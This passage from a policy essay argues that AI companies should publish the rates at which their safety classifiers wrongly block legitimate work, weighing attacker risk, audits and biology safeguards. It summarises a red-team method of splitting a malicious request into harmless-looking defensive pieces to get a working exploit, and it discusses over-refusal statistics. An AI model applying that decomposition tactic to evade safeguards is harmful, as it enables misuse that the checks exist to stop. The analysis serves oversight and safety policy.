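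A company would have to update the page whenever it changed a classifier, not only when it released a model. OpenAI already updates its documents this way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log that begins six days after publication, and its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for later versions. OpenAI also publishes separate transparency reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety, and could report false blocks there too.

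It would help if the company also said what result would make it change a safeguard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's results on tests for dangerous biological abilities rise with each model, but that readers don't know how high they would have to be to trigger stricter rules. A false-block rate of 9% is similarly hard to interpret if nobody has said whether 9% is acceptable.

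### Whether the figures would help attackers

An average over several months reveals much less to attackers than a notice that a particular request has set off a safeguard, which lets them reword the request and try again. Anthropic has given some support to the worry that openness helps attackers, but its warning was about these notices. When it made Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development visible in June, it said that visible safeguards are easier to get around and that it expected more false positives as a result, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. Anyone with an account can already test what the safeguards block, as Trajectory Labs did for Anthropic by sending Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours.

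A detailed breakdown would be riskier. If a company reported that it blocked 30% of malware questions but only 0.1% of patching requests, an attacker would know to disguise an attack as patching. Trajectory's testers thought of this tactic without such a breakdown. In ten sessions they split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of those they got a working exploit with help from a weaker model. A capable attacker would therefore probably learn little from rates for broad kinds of work. The company should not publish its classifier's scores, examples close to the boundary, or rates for narrow subjects such as one type of exploit.

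*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that a hidden restriction can do more harm through suspicion than through its direct effects. If many users worry that the model is deliberately giving them bad answers, that could be worse than an open restriction affecting ten times as many queries. Users who can see the rate of false blocks for their own kind of work have less reason to guess whether they are affected.

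If even broad rates seem too revealing, a company could publish bands, such as under 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 20%, and over 20%. Bands would hide the table's hypothetical improvement from 14% to 9%, because both rates fall in the same band. The company could publish the exact rate six months later. By then the classifier would often have been retired, given how quickly Anthropic replaced Fable 5's. The delayed figure would be little use to an attacker or a buyer, but outsiders could use it to check the earlier band.

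### Easy tests and honest companies

A company that designs its own exercise has a reason to choose tasks its model will pass. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with laws that require companies to report the results of risk assessments but set no minimum standard for the assessments. Companies can then test less so that they have less to report. For false blocks, an outside body could draw tasks at random from a list of real incidents, give the same tasks to every company's model, and reveal them only after the test. Companies could still train their classifiers on the same general kind of task, but that would be welcome if it reduced false blocks in real incidents.

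Voluntary reporting also puts the first company to do it at a disadvantage. A provider that publishes a 9% false-block rate for incident responders looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if that competitor blocks 30%. Differences between providers could be that large. Among the open models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, refusals of harmless prompts varied far more than compliance with harmful prompts.

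Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem. This makes sense for incident reports, where the aim is to learn about new dangers. It would be less helpful for false blocks, because a hospital choosing a provider needs to know which company blocked 9% and which blocked 30%. The companies could publish combined figures for a trial year while they agree on definitions, and then all publish their individual figures on the same date.

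### Pressure to weaken biology safeguards

The most serious objection is that publishing false-block rates would push companies to block less where caution is most valuable. Anthropic blocked biology broadly at Fable 5's launch because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and the model could give attackers abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial biology can also look the same. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, whose staff would know how to make a request look like ordinary research.

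A rough calculation shows why a high false-block rate may be worth accepting here. Suppose legitimate biologists lose 20,000 hours a year to broad blocking, or about ten years of full-time work, but the blocking also reduces the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in 100,000. That would save an expected ten lives a year, which most people would value far more than the lost hours. But nobody can measure a probability that small, and the answer could change if the blocked work included a treatment that would have saved lives.

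The calculation supports strict safeguards in biology, but it isn't a reason to hide how often they block legitimate users. A company could report that it blocks 60% of legitimate virology tasks, explain why, and leave the classifier unchanged. Regulators could avoid setting a maximum false-block rate in any field where misuse could kill thousands of people, and buyers could leave those fields out when they rank providers. If companies also published how much misuse their safeguards missed on the same page, readers could see when a company had cut false blocks simply by letting more misuse through.

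Anthropic's launch decision looks more reasonable when compared with a delay. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. If it had delayed the launch to improve them, biologists would have been left with an older model anyway, so they lost little, provided that fallback worked properly and the broad blocking was temporary. By November, Anthropic had expanded its verification programme for life scientists. The table would show how long the remaining users had to wait.

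Governments have punished companies for missed misuse but not for false blocks, which already puts some pressure on companies to block too much. Reporting both errors would make that pressure a little more even. But if journalists used the table to rank the most "censored" models, a company criticized for its false-block rate in biology might loosen its classifier to avoid bad press. This is a good reason to start with incident response and clinical work, where a single missed harmful request is much less likely to be catastrophic.

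### Outside auditors

Customers can't check most of these figures, because only the company has the traffic data. The Digital Services Act addresses the same problem by requiring the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor of AI safeguards could draw its own sample of blocked requests, ask the customers involved what they were trying to do, and confirm that both error rates came from the same settings. Under a confidentiality agreement, it could also see the exact rates and boundary examples that the company withholds from the public.

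An auditor would have to take a sample every month, because Anthropic deletes nearly all of Fable's stored traffic after 30 days, and an auditor who came once a year would find only about a month of records. The company would have to remove patients' names and working passwords from each sample before handing it over. An auditor that depends on the company for next year's contract may be reluctant to publish bad news, which is a reason to let a regulator choose the auditor even if the company pays.

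Arnold and Llerena think outside auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after an incident like the Hugging Face breach. They are mainly thinking of OpenAI's part in it, but an auditor could also investigate the refusals. With access to the provider's logs and the response team's notes, the auditor could supply the counts and times missing from Hugging Face's account.
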